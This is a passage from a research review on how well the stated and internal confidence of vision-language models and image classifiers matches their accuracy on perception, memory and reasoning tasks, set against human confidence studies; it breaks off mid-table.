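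GPT-4 on the sketches and GPT-4o on the trivia each got about 63% right, so their confidence can be compared at equal accuracy. GPT-4 was overconfident by 18 points and GPT-4o by 15, so there is no sign of extra doubt about pictures. The comparison is rough because the models differ and guessing helps much more with the trivia.

Gemini 1.5 Flash did both tasks, and its overconfidence was more than twice as large on the sketches as on the trivia. Nearly all of the difference came from its accuracy, which was 5% on the sketches and 45% on the trivia. Its estimates were almost the same, at 72% and 75%.

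Claude Sonnet's estimates were just as steady. Sonnet 3.5 was underconfident on the trivia questions, estimating that it had got 68% right when it had got 73%. Its successor, Sonnet 3.7, gave the same estimate on the university questions but was overconfident, because it had got only 64% right.

Doing the sketch task made the models' estimates of their own scores less accurate. GPT-4 predicted 13.2, which was nearly right, but raised its estimate to 16.1 afterwards. Gemini named about one drawing in twenty, but raised its estimate from 10.0 to 14.4. People lowered theirs slightly, towards their true score.

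Confidence in individual answers distinguished right from wrong better on the sketches than on the trivia. Its AUROC on the sketches was 0.79 for people and 0.76 for GPT-4, compared with 0.50 for people and 0.57 for GPT-4o on the trivia. People and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident about the same sketches, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 20 words. Cash and colleagues collected these data between May 2024 and March 2025, so none of the models is current.

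### From seeing to applying

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested stated confidence in a wider range of vision-language models. One of their tests, VideoMMMU, has three types of questions about educational videos, ranging from a mostly perceptual task to a reasoning task. Perception questions are about information shown in the video, comprehension questions test whether the model understood it, and adaptation questions require the model to apply what the video taught to a new problem. The models saw 32 frames from each video and wrote out their reasoning before answering.

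The published results give accuracy and ECE but not mean confidence. Mean confidence differs from accuracy by at most the ECE, so it cannot be higher than accuracy plus ECE. It equals that sum if the model was never underconfident in any bin. That is a reasonable assumption for most of these models, which were overconfident across a wide range of confidence levels on one of the other tests. It is not a reasonable assumption for o3, which was much better calibrated.

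| Model | Part of VideoMMMU | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Perception | 74.9 | 0.225 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Comprehension | 62.3 | 0.342 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Adaptation | 40.8 | 0.549 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Perception | 80.0 | 0.161 | 96.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Comprehension | 69.7 | 0.248 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adaptation | 44.3 | 0.443 | 88.6 |
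| o3 | Perception | 74.6 | 0.073 | 81.9 |
| o3 | Comprehension | 71.2 | 0.051 | 76.3 |
| o3 | Adaptation | 41.7 | 0.092 | 50.9 |

GPT-4.1 seems to have been almost equally confident on every test. If the assumption holds, its mean confidence fell by less than 2 points between perception and adaptation while its accuracy fell by 34, which is a b of about 0.05 in the linear account of difficulty. The same method puts its mean confidence between 95% and 97% on the study's other four tests, which cover college subjects, facts about things in pictures, and two kinds of visual mathematics. Its calibration error more than doubled between perception and adaptation, which could look like the human pattern of worse self-assessment in reasoning, but the increase would come almost entirely from the drop in accuracy.

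The confidence of o3, a reasoning model that can work with images as part of its chain of thought, did follow its accuracy. By the same limit, its mean confidence fell by at least 16 points, from at least 67% on perception to at most 51% on adaptation. It isn't known whether o3's small errors were toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

Some models had similar accuracy on different tests. The reasoning model o1 got 73% of the perception questions right, 70% of the college-subject questions and 71% of the factual questions about pictures. By the same calculation, its mean confidence was about 93%, 95% and 85% respectively. Skywork-R1V2, another reasoning model, got 60% right on perception and 59% on comprehension, with mean confidence of about 83% and 86%.

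These models were thus 2 or 3 points less confident about perception than about harder thinking at nearly equal accuracy. That is the direction of the human difference, but it is small, and both models were still about 20 points overconfident on perception. On the factual questions, where a model has to recognise something and then recall a fact about it, o1 was less confident than on perception, which is the opposite of the human pattern. (That comparison is slightly inexact because the researchers left unattempted factual questions out of the ECE.)

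Xuan and colleagues concluded that models trained to reason with images are better calibrated. But that group contains only OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and o4-mini was often much worse calibrated than o3. Even o3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.242 on the mathematics test MathVista.

The MathVista scores may be unreliable. Xuan and colleagues measured an accuracy of 45.5% for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.7% on the same questions. Differences in prompts or marking could explain the gap. If Xuan and colleagues' figure is lower because they marked correct answers wrong, the models were less overconfident on MathVista than they seem.

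### The same problem as a picture and as text

Tests of perception and reasoning usually differ in content as well as in the skill they measure. IsoBench avoids the difference in content by presenting the same problems in mathematics, games, science and algorithms as images or as text. For example, a graph can be a drawing or a table of its connections. Most of these problems require reasoning in either form, so comparing the two forms shows what happens when a model must first read the problem from a picture.

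Nine of the ten models that Xuan and colleagues tested were worse calibrated with images.

| Model | ECE with images | ECE with text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.412 | 0.198 |
| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 |

The exception, o3, was better calibrated with images overall, but not in mathematics or games.

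People who doubted their eyes would be less confident about problems shown as images. Qwen2.5-VL, the only model with detailed results for images in this format, doesn't seem to follow that pattern. The 72-billion-parameter version got 24% of the games problems and 61% of the algorithms problems right, and its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) add up to 97% and 99%. If the model was overconfident throughout, these sums are its average confidence, which barely changed between the two sets. Over all the image problems it got 54% right, and the sum is again 97%. If it was equally confident with text, its accuracy there was about 77%, and its calibration was worse with images only because it got more of them wrong.

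If a model misreads a diagram and then reasons correctly from the misreading, checking its reasoning won't reveal the error. Xuan and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-VL describe the image and give its confidence in the description, then solve the problem and give its confidence in the answer. For the larger version, the expected calibration error (ECE) on images fell from 0.431 to 0.365. Its accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, which would explain half of the improvement if its confidence stayed the same. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a way to train models to give separate confidences for seeing and reasoning.

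*Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) reports that, in a task about the order of events in a video, Qwen2.5-72B was much more uncertain when the possible answers were pictures than when they were text. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about equally overconfident with both. The researchers measured uncertainty by converting each model's logits for the four answers into perplexity, which is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one answer and 4 when it spreads it evenly. Qwen's greater uncertainty with pictures resembles the human difference. But both models had low accuracy on the task, and without a comparison at equal accuracy, Qwen's uncertainty may only reflect that the visual answers were harder for it.

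### Spoiling the picture

Researchers can make a visual task harder by damaging the image, without changing the question. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, did this with noise, blur and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. They tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now old, on 36 easy questions about photographs, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks. In one example, they asked GPT-4V what was on a sheep that had a tag on its ear. It answered correctly with 95% confidence. When they added some noise to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

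All three models were overconfident on the easy questions, even when the photographs were undamaged. Their mean stated confidence was above their accuracy at every level of damage. As damage increased, confidence stayed fairly stable while accuracy slipped. On the hard questions, the gap was larger and grew more clearly with severity. With 36 photographs, a single answer moves accuracy by almost 3 points, but the direction of the gap was the same for all three models and all three kinds of damage.

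Models sometimes declined to answer when the damage was severe, and the researchers excluded those cases when calculating both confidence and accuracy. A refusal can be a better sign of doubt than a confidence percentage, but models don't refuse often enough. In *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 28 vision-language models over 12,000 questions whose answers weren't in the picture, such as why a group of elephants had gathered by the water. On average, the models declined only 21% of them. The rate is low partly because they kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer.

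Internal confidence can be just as insensitive to damage. When Du and colleagues added noise to the parts of an image that mattered for the question, accuracy fell sharply while internal confidence stayed almost level. They then tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual mathematics problems with several kinds of damage. On their scale, confidence fell by 0.32 with noise and by 0.24 when something covered part of the image. It rose slightly when they changed the viewpoint or turned the image into a coarse mosaic.

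Their measure may understate the model's uncertainty because it averages over every token of the written answer, and most of those tokens are ordinary wording and arithmetic. If the model is unsure only of the one number it must read from a diagram, the average will hardly change.

Du and colleagues also trained the model to be more confident with the original image than with the damaged one, and more confident when right than when wrong. After this training, the model was more sensitive to damage, and its confidence fell by 0.86 to 1.39 depending on the kind of damage. But it was still very badly calibrated, as its ECE on undamaged images fell only from 64.6 to 62.2 points.

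One reason for this insensitivity may be that models often rely on text more than on what they see. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, gave ten models a video, a sound and a written description of the same thing, such as a guitar, and asked a question like how many strings it has. They then replaced one or more of the three with material about something else. Replacing the text lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points, compared with 6.1 for the video, even though people could identify the subject equally well from either.

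When all three had been replaced, human annotators thought that declining to answer was right in about 98% of cases, yet the models' mean internal confidence still ranged from roughly 60% to 100%. A model could rightly be confident if it chose "can't tell", which was one of the answer options. But VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4 almost never declined, so their high confidence was clearly a fault.

### One figure for every photograph

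*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) provides the clearest example of confidence that doesn't depend on the picture. Ferdous showed Qwen2-VL-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, 100 photographs of food and asked it to choose the name of each dish from four options. Ferdous then repeated the test with six kinds of damage common in phone photographs, each at three levels. In all 19 conditions, the model's mean stated confidence was between 87% and 90%.

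Its accuracy also stayed high in most conditions, but fell sharply in very dark images. The table shows the nearly constant confidence at different levels of accuracy.

| Photographs | Accuracy (%) | Mean stated confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99 | 90 | −9 |
| Dark | 92 | 87–90 | −5 to −2 |
| Strong glare | 87 | 87–90 | 0 to +3 |
| Very dark | 22 | 87 | +65 |

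The model is underconfident about clear photographs, roughly calibrated under strong glare and severely overconfident in the dark, where its accuracy is no better than chance. Someone who tested it only on clear photographs might conclude that it is underconfident about what it sees, as people are.

Constant confidence is the linear account with b equal to zero. A model that always gives 90% confidence will be 9 points underconfident on photographs if it gets 99% of them right, and 20 points overconfident on trivia if it gets 70% right. Those results look like the classic human pattern, even though the model's confidence doesn't depend on whether the task is perception or recall. The same constant would give the reverse pattern with blurred photographs and very easy trivia.

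For Qwen2-VL-2B, b is about 0.04 between clear and very dark photographs, even lower than for the people who judged lines in Baranski and Petrusic's second experiment. The people who compared weights and rectangles at Uppsala, however, stayed about equally underconfident when the task became harder. Constant confidence can't produce that result, so the same pattern in a model would be much better evidence that it doubts what it sees.

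Correcting the model's confidence using only clear photographs makes its calibration worse on very dark ones. Ferdous fitted a single rescaling of the stated confidence to the clear photographs and applied it to every photograph. The correction pushed confidence up towards 99%, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on clear photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. On very dark photographs, the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

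The model's internal confidence, which Ferdous measured as the mean probability of the tokens in its answer, was on average hardly better matched to accuracy than its stated confidence. It fell by about 6 points between clear and very dark photographs, while accuracy fell by 77. But it was much better at distinguishing errors from correct answers. Its AUROC was 0.91 with strong glare, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence, and 0.96 with heavy motion blur, compared with 0.57. It lost this advantage in very dark images, where its AUROC was 0.62 and the margin of error included 0.5.

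Some of these figures depend on very few errors, because each condition has only about 100 photographs. Ferdous reports an internal AUROC of 0.92 for clear photographs, but accuracy there was 99%, so there was only one wrong answer. The AUROC shows only that this error had lower confidence than 92% of the right answers. The results for glare and blur are more convincing because they include about 13 errors for glare and about 7 for blur.

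The other model in the study, SmolVLM, rarely gave a confidence figure. Its internal confidence also separated right from wrong answers, but less well than Qwen2-VL-2B's, and both failed in very dark images. Ferdous adds that the examples in the prompt may have encouraged Qwen2-VL-2B to keep reporting 90% confidence.

Larger models can also give nearly constant confidence. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports a test of three commercial models on detecting fractures in X-rays of children's wrists. The prompt explained how to use the confidence scale, but Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 90 for 99.4% of the images, and its mean confidence was 90.0 whether it was right or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence varied more, but it averaged 79.0 for right answers and 79.2 for wrong ones.

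### Underconfidence that comes from the measure

In the same X-ray test, GPT-4o mostly gave high figures when it answered that there was a fracture and low figures when it answered that there wasn't. It seems to have reported the probability of a fracture rather than the probability that its answer was right. A figure of 10 after "no fracture" would then mean that the model was 90% sure, and reading it as 10% confidence would wrongly make the model look severely underconfident.

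Captions also give a false impression of underconfidence. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) measured internal confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each answer. SmolVLM2-500M, a model small enough to run on a phone, captioned 2,000 photographs. Erol counted 92.2% of the captions as correct and found an ECE of 0.431. That would put the model's mean confidence near 49%, about 43 points below its accuracy.

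That comparison measures both accuracy and confidence poorly. A caption counted as correct if it shared a single content word with the reference caption, so a badly wrong description could pass. The probability of each word also depends on how many good ways there are to phrase a caption. A model can identify a dog on a sofa with full confidence and still split probability between "sofa" and "couch", and between "lying" and "resting", and each split lowers its measured confidence. Erol points out both problems and attributes some of the apparent underconfidence to the length of the captions.

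This is less likely with short answers to questions about pictures. On 2,000 such questions, the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an internal confidence of about 0.999 on nearly every answer but got 55.6% right. It was overconfident by about 44 percentage points, and no plausible change in the measure would remove that gap.

### Classifiers that do doubt what they see

The best example of machine underconfidence about pictures comes from image classifiers rather than multimodal models. A classifier assigns a probability to each category in a fixed list instead of writing text, and the highest probability is its internal confidence. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

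The newer classifiers were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt named 86.2% of the photographs correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. If all of that calibration error is underconfidence, its mean confidence was about 77%. A classifier's confidence varies from image to image, so this gap doesn't come from a constant confidence that happens to fall below a high accuracy.

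Hekler and colleagues then tested the classifiers on images with 19 kinds of damage at five levels. Accuracy fell as the damage increased, but so did the newer classifiers' calibration error. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains this pattern in an earlier group of classifiers. Damage tends to push classifiers towards overconfidence, which offsets the bias of those that start out underconfident and makes them better calibrated.

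ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even with severe damage, which makes it more similar than any of the chat models to the people who compared weights and rectangles at Uppsala. But the likely causes are different. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* argues that classifiers become artificially underconfident when they are trained with label smoothing, which teaches them to aim for slightly less than 100% on the correct category. The underconfidence would then come from the training target, regardless of what the classifier was learning to recognise.

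The underconfidence also depends on the images. Hekler and colleagues found that results from ImageNet carried over poorly to four sets of medical images. These classifiers can't answer questions about facts or solve puzzles, so nobody can check whether they are less confident about what they see than about what they know.

### The newest models

No published study seems to report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy on visual tasks for frontier models released in 2026. The results for o3, from April 2025, show that a model's stated confidence can follow its accuracy on these tasks, so today's strongest models may not behave like GPT-4.1 or the small open models.

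*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested three somewhat newer models, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, along with the older GPT-4o. It used 94 multiple-choice ultrasound cases to compare ways of measuring confidence, including asking a model for a percentage and checking how consistently it gives the same answer. Reading an ultrasound image takes medical knowledge as well as sight, so even a clear result would not show whether a model had low confidence in what it saw or in its medical knowledge.

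## Does the signal behind the answer behave alike in seeing, remembering and reasoning?

Many models in the picture tests stated nearly the same confidence whatever the task, but the logits behind their answers may be more informative. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the difference between the logits of two possible answers in visual comparisons, city-population comparisons and questions about blurred scenes. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on all three tasks.

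A large logit difference could accompany correct answers for many reasons. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the difference behaves like the quantity an ideal observer would use to work out its chance of being right. They took the test from neuroscience, where researchers call this kind of calculation statistical decision confidence.

### From evidence to confidence

Suppose an observer has to say which of two patches has the higher contrast. Let Δ be the true difference, positive when the right-hand patch has more contrast and negative when the left-hand one does. Noise in the observer, ε, distorts this evidence and leaves a hidden decision variable:

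d = Δ + ε.

The observer chooses "right" if d is positive and "left" if it is negative. The farther d is from zero, the more likely the choice is to be correct, and that probability is the observer's confidence.

For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and comparisons of every strength are equally common over a wide range, a choice is correct with probability Φ(|d|), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% when d is 0, 84% when d is 1 and 98% when d is 2.

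On an easy comparison, with Δ = 2, the observer makes an error only if the noise is below −2. Noise of −2.2 gives d = −0.2 and a confidence of 58%, while noise of −3 gives d = −1 and a confidence of 84%. Noise of −2.2 is eight times as likely as noise of −3, so most errors on easy comparisons have d close to 0 and low confidence. On a hard comparison, with Δ = 0.5, noise of −0.7 and −1.5 gives the same two values of d. Noise of −0.7 is only 2.4 times as likely as noise of −1.5, so a larger share of the errors have high confidence.

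| Strength of evidence | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence when right (%) | Mean confidence when wrong (%) | Overconfidence over all answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 75 | 75 | +25 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 79 | 71 | +8 |
| 2 | 98 | 93 | 64 | −5 |

The last column shows a hard-easy effect, even though this observer is perfectly calibrated over the whole range of comparisons. The gaps appear only because the table sorts trials by a strength the observer can't see. Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016), in *Signatures of a Statistical Computation in the Human Sense of Confidence*, derived the 75% figure for evidence that favours neither answer. They concluded that middling confidence in such cases doesn't show that people judge their own chances badly.

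### Four predictions for a model

If the logit difference reflects a decision variable like d, four things should follow:

1. The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it gets stronger.
2. The logit difference, with its sign, rises steadily with the evidence.
3. Among stimuli of equal strength, answers with a larger logit difference, in either direction, are right more often.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the logit difference grows for right answers and shrinks for wrong ones. On a graph the two lines spread apart, and researchers call the pattern a folded X.

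Almost any score that puts the stimuli in the right order would satisfy the first two predictions. The other two are stricter because they depend on variation that the strength of the evidence doesn't explain.

In people, noise in the nervous system supplies that variation, but a deterministic model produces identical logits whenever it gets the same image. Kumaran and colleagues therefore made many different images at each strength. They drew new random textures for the contrast patches, moved the circles by up to six pixels, and changed the size of the shapes by up to 6%. These changes don't affect the right answer, but they push the model's signal up or down much as noise would.

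### Visual comparisons

The models judged which of two textured patches had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a rounded square was more angular or more round. Qwen, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B answered in a single word or letter. Gemini Flash 3, a reasoning model, did only the contrast task. Its logits become extreme once it has written an answer, so Kumaran and colleagues cut off its reasoning at 90% of its length and then asked for the answer.

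They dropped Gemma 4's results for circle size because the model was right only 50.9% of the time and mostly favoured one answer. Eight of the remaining nine combinations of model and task showed the folded X. The exception was Gemma 3 on contrast, where the logit difference on wrong answers stayed flat as the evidence got stronger. Even there, answers with a larger logit difference were more often correct when the evidence was equally strong.

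On Qwen's contrast judgments, the logit difference also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the true strength of the evidence did, with an AUROC of 0.907 compared with 0.864. Combining the two gave an AUROC of 0.926.

However, a fixed preference for one answer can produce some of these patterns without any noise. Qwen was reluctant to say that the lower circle was larger, and chose the two answers equally often only when the lower circle's radius was about 6% greater. On the scale Kumaran and colleagues used, that is a shift of 0.08. In a noiseless model with the same preference, the signal would be the size difference minus 0.08. If the lower circle is larger by 0.05, the signal is −0.03 and the model wrongly picks the upper circle. If the upper circle is larger by 0.05, the signal is −0.13, so the model is right and its signal is further from zero. For the same size difference,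 right answers therefore come with stronger signals than wrong ones, and the signal on wrong answers shrinks as the size difference approaches 0.08.

The shape task largely avoids this problem. Kumaran and colleagues set the boundary between angular and round at the point where each model's own choices were evenly split, and all three models that did the task showed the folded X. But a "right" answer in this task is only one that agrees with the model's usual boundary. For Gemma 3, the researchers also reanalysed the size task around the model's own boundary, and the logit difference still predicted accuracy at equal strength.

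### City populations

For the memory task, Kumaran and colleagues gave Qwen 50,000 pairs of large cities and asked which city in each pair had more inhabitants. They measured the strength of the evidence as the logarithm of the ratio between the two populations. This is a poor measure of the information available to the model, since it may have learned much about one large city and very little about another.

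Qwen got only 61.8% right, but its signal matched all four predictions. The logit difference rose on average with the population ratio and predicted accuracy among pairs with similar ratios, and the folded X appeared. Gemma 3 got 60.5% right and showed the same patterns.

Position bias is a concern here too, because Qwen chose the first city 65% of the time. Gemma 3 was tested on every pair in both orders and chose the first city 45% of the time. Its bias was weaker but its folded X was clearer, so position bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

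The patterns are alike in seeing and remembering, but the signal was much less useful on the city task. Its AUROC there was 0.59 for both models, little better than guessing, whereas Qwen's was 0.907 on the contrast task. Lower accuracy on the city task may explain part of that drop. Qwen also answered with a single letter, so the city task tests a quick comparison from memory and may involve the same shortcuts that Lehmann and colleagues found.

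Sanders and colleagues had made a similar comparison in people. Over 22,427 trials, five people heard a stream of clicks in each ear and judged which stream was faster. Another 27 people judged which of two countries had more inhabitants, a question similar to the city-size ones in older human research. Both groups rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer. In both tasks, as the evidence grew stronger, confidence rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones. It was near 3 when the evidence favoured neither side.

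Not every human experiment finds this. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* (2016), a study using moving dots, three participants were more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger, and a fourth showed no clear trend.

### Blurred scenes

To test visual reasoning, Kumaran and colleagues used CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. Some questions asked whether two groups of objects were equal in number. Others asked only whether the scene contained an object with two given features, such as a certain colour and shape. They blurred the images to make the questions harder. The last two columns of the table show how much the size of the logit difference changes for each standard deviation of added sharpness.

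| Questions | Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, blur alone | AUROC, blur and logit difference | Change on right answers | Change on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | Qwen | 73.8 | 0.666 | 0.726 | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| Equal numbers | Gemini Flash 3 | 73.4 | 0.632 | 0.703 | +1.18 | −0.09 |
| Object present | Qwen | 76.1 | 0.774 | 0.825 | +1.22 | +0.02 |
| Object present | Gemini Flash 3 | 72.1 | 0.673 | 0.703 | +0.62 | +0.14 |

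The logit difference still helped to predict which answers were right, and generally did so even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for the number of objects, the variety of colours and how crowded the scene was. But the folded X pattern did not appear. On wrong answers, the logit difference rose slightly for Qwen's number questions and stayed about flat in the other three cases.

Gemini's results are better evidence than Qwen's because Gemini answered both questions where "yes" was correct and questions where "no" was correct. Qwen had a strong tendency to say "yes", so Kumaran and colleagues kept only its questions where "yes" was correct. That tendency therefore strengthened every right answer Qwen gave, which could make the signal look more informative than it is.

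Kumaran and colleagues don't count the missing pattern as a failure. More contrast on the right favours the answer "right", but less blur doesn't favour "yes" or "no". Nobody knows how blur changes the model's hidden evidence, so nobody can work out what an ideal observer's errors would look like. The model might be using irrelevant information, missing relevant information, or combining the right information badly. It might also be correctly calculating its chance of being right from evidence that the experimenters haven't identified.

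*The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019) offers a more specific explanation, drawn from work on human confidence. Its simulations show that the pattern depends on the observer not knowing how hard each trial is. In the paper's example, a driver in heavy rain is unsure whether a traffic light is red or green. The driver can see the rain and should be less confident because of it. An observer who can tell that conditions are good will sensibly trust a clear impression more, including on the rare occasions when it is wrong, so confidence rises with clarity on both right and wrong answers. If the observer can judge the conditions only roughly, confidence in wrong answers can stay flat as clarity increases.

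Blur is as visible as rain, so a model that takes the blur into account might well produce the results in the table. The questions about whether an object was present support this explanation, because the folded X was missing there too, even though these questions need no counting and are close to pure perception. That suggests the change came more from the blur than from the reasoning. But if falling, flat and rising lines are all compatible with ideal confidence, the blurred scenes can't show whether the signal works the same way when a model reasons. A better test would vary how strongly the evidence favours one answer, for example by changing the difference between the two numbers of objects.

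### Withholding an answer

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Qwen acts on its signal. After each contrast judgment, they showed it the image and its answer again. It could give that answer to the user or abstain. They instructed it to abstain if it didn't think the answer had a 60% chance of being correct, "although this will disappoint the user".

Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. Of those it gave, 99.95% were right, but so were 91.2% of those it withheld.

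Taken literally, this is severe underconfidence. Qwen treated answers that were right 91% of the time as if each had less than a 60% chance of being right, an error of at least 31 points. If each one's chance had been that low, Qwen's accuracy on the whole set could have been at most 65%, but it was 92.2%.

But Kumaran and colleagues chose the 60% wording by trial and error, to get enough given and withheld answers for analysis. Qwen gave nearly every answer with more permissive prompts and withheld nearly every answer with stricter ones. A different wording could therefore have made the same model look overconfident about the same images, so the 87.7% is weak evidence of the probability Qwen assigns to its answers.

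The logit difference was a better predictor of which answers Qwen would withhold than the strength of the evidence was, with an AUROC of 0.840 against 0.796. A rule that withholds the answers with the smallest logit differences matched Qwen's decisions on 91.6% of trials. A rule that withheld the same share of answers as Qwen, but chose them at random, would match its decisions on about 78%.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested the same link for recall in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, made the models answer every one, and measured their internal confidence. Then they added a fifth option, to abstain, and told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In a later test, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given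 threshold.

| Model | Accuracy without the option to abstain (%) | Questions withheld when free to choose (%) | Internal confidence at which it withheld half (%) | Instructed threshold at which it withheld half of its 80%-confidence answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 56.6 | 77 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 27.2 | 38 | 54 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7 | 82.0 | 74 | 76 |

Lower confidence made every model more likely to abstain. For GPT-4o, confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. But GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%.

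The models also differed greatly in how much confidence they needed before answering. A model that followed the threshold exactly would have 80 in the last column. DeepSeek came close, while GPT-4o was far more cautious than its instructions required. The prompt's wording also affected how often Gemma abstained. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma hardly ever abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. Gemma's figure in the last column comes from the paraphrase that produced the most abstentions.

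To test for cause and effect, they changed Gemma's internal activity directly. They averaged the activity over 25 questions where Gemma was much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining, did the same for 25 questions where the gap was small, and took the difference. Adding this difference to Gemma's activity during new questions made it answer more often, and subtracting it made it abstain more often. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest subtraction and 7.0% at the strongest addition.

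The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in the rule Gemma applied to its confidence. The result shows that activity inside the model controls whether it abstains. It is weaker evidence that this activity represents confidence in the answer, because the researchers selected the questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to abstaining, so the activity may also reflect a general tendency to abstain. They also found that the models' stated confidence helped to predict abstention independently of the logits, although it was worse than the logits at identifying right answers.

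### An order without a fixed scale

All four predictions are about which answers get a larger signal than others. Doubling every logit difference would not change these patterns, but it would raise a confidence of 88% to 98%.

For each task, Kumaran and colleagues turn the differences into probabilities using the constant that gave the smallest calibration error. Good calibration after this step shows that a single constant is enough to correct the signal, but not whether the model was overconfident or underconfident beforehand, because the constant removes most of any such error.

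The size of the constant does give some information about direction, because a value above 1 means that the original probabilities were too extreme. In the recall study, the constants were 4.1 for GPT-4o, 5.1 for Gemma and 29.3 for DeepSeek, so the uncorrected probabilities were heavily overconfident. Comparing one model's constants on visual and memory tasks of equal accuracy would come closer to testing the human pattern, but Kumaran and colleagues don't make this comparison.

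The patterns also leave open whether the signal represents the probability of being right or only the strength of the evidence, regardless of its reliability. The same apparent difference between two patches is less reliable evidence in fog than on a clear day, so the probability of being right should be lower in fog. Kumaran and colleagues say that their visual tasks can't separate the two possibilities, because the tasks didn't vary reliability independently of strength.

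The same uncertainty affects the human results. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* points out that the experiment by Sanders and colleagues couldn't settle whether people calculate a probability. In *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) compared 16 models of confidence on three experiments. Models based on the raw strength of evidence fitted people's responses better than models that calculate a probability.

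Sanders and colleagues didn't tie their confidence scale to probabilities either. They asked for ratings from 1 to 5 to avoid the difficulties people have in estimating probabilities, then matched their model to how often each person used each rating. People who gave the top rating in the country task were right 78.6% of the time. We can't tell whether that is overconfidence, because the researchers didn't ask them what probability they meant by a 5.

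## What does the stated figure respond to?

A model can give well-calibrated percentages without examining any of its answers. Suppose it gets 90% of picture questions and 60% of puzzles right, and writes "90%" after every picture question and "60%" after every puzzle. Its calibration error is zero. With 100 questions of each kind, its AUROC over all 200 answers is 0.70, which is above chance only because the percentages separate the easier kind of question from the harder one. Within each kind, its AUROC is 0.5, because every answer gets the same percentage.

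*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning from confidence stated afterwards. The earlier figure can only estimate whether the model will solve the question, while the later one should estimate whether the answer it gave is right. A model could still base the later figure on the question alone. Researchers test for this by altering or hiding parts of the model's response and checking whether its stated confidence changes.

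### Swapping the description, the reasoning or the answer

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) divided a vision-language model's response into a description of the image, the reasoning and the answer. They replaced one part, kept the rest the same, and compared the probabilities the model gave to each confidence score from 0 to 10. The questions came from four sets of mathematics problems with pictures, so they required both perception and reasoning.

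They compared the probabilities using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average and is zero when the two are identical. They counted a divergence of up to 0.1 as almost no change, which is a loose standard. For example, if a model gives a probability of 90% to a score of 9 and 10% to a score of 5, and a swap changes these to 60% and 40%, the divergence is below 0.1 even though mean confidence has fallen from 8.6 to 7.4 out of 10.

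The table shows how often a swap left confidence almost unchanged in Qwen3-VL-4B before and after training with the method described in *VL-Calibration*.

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B (% of swaps) | After training (% of swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual description | About 40 | 82–90 |
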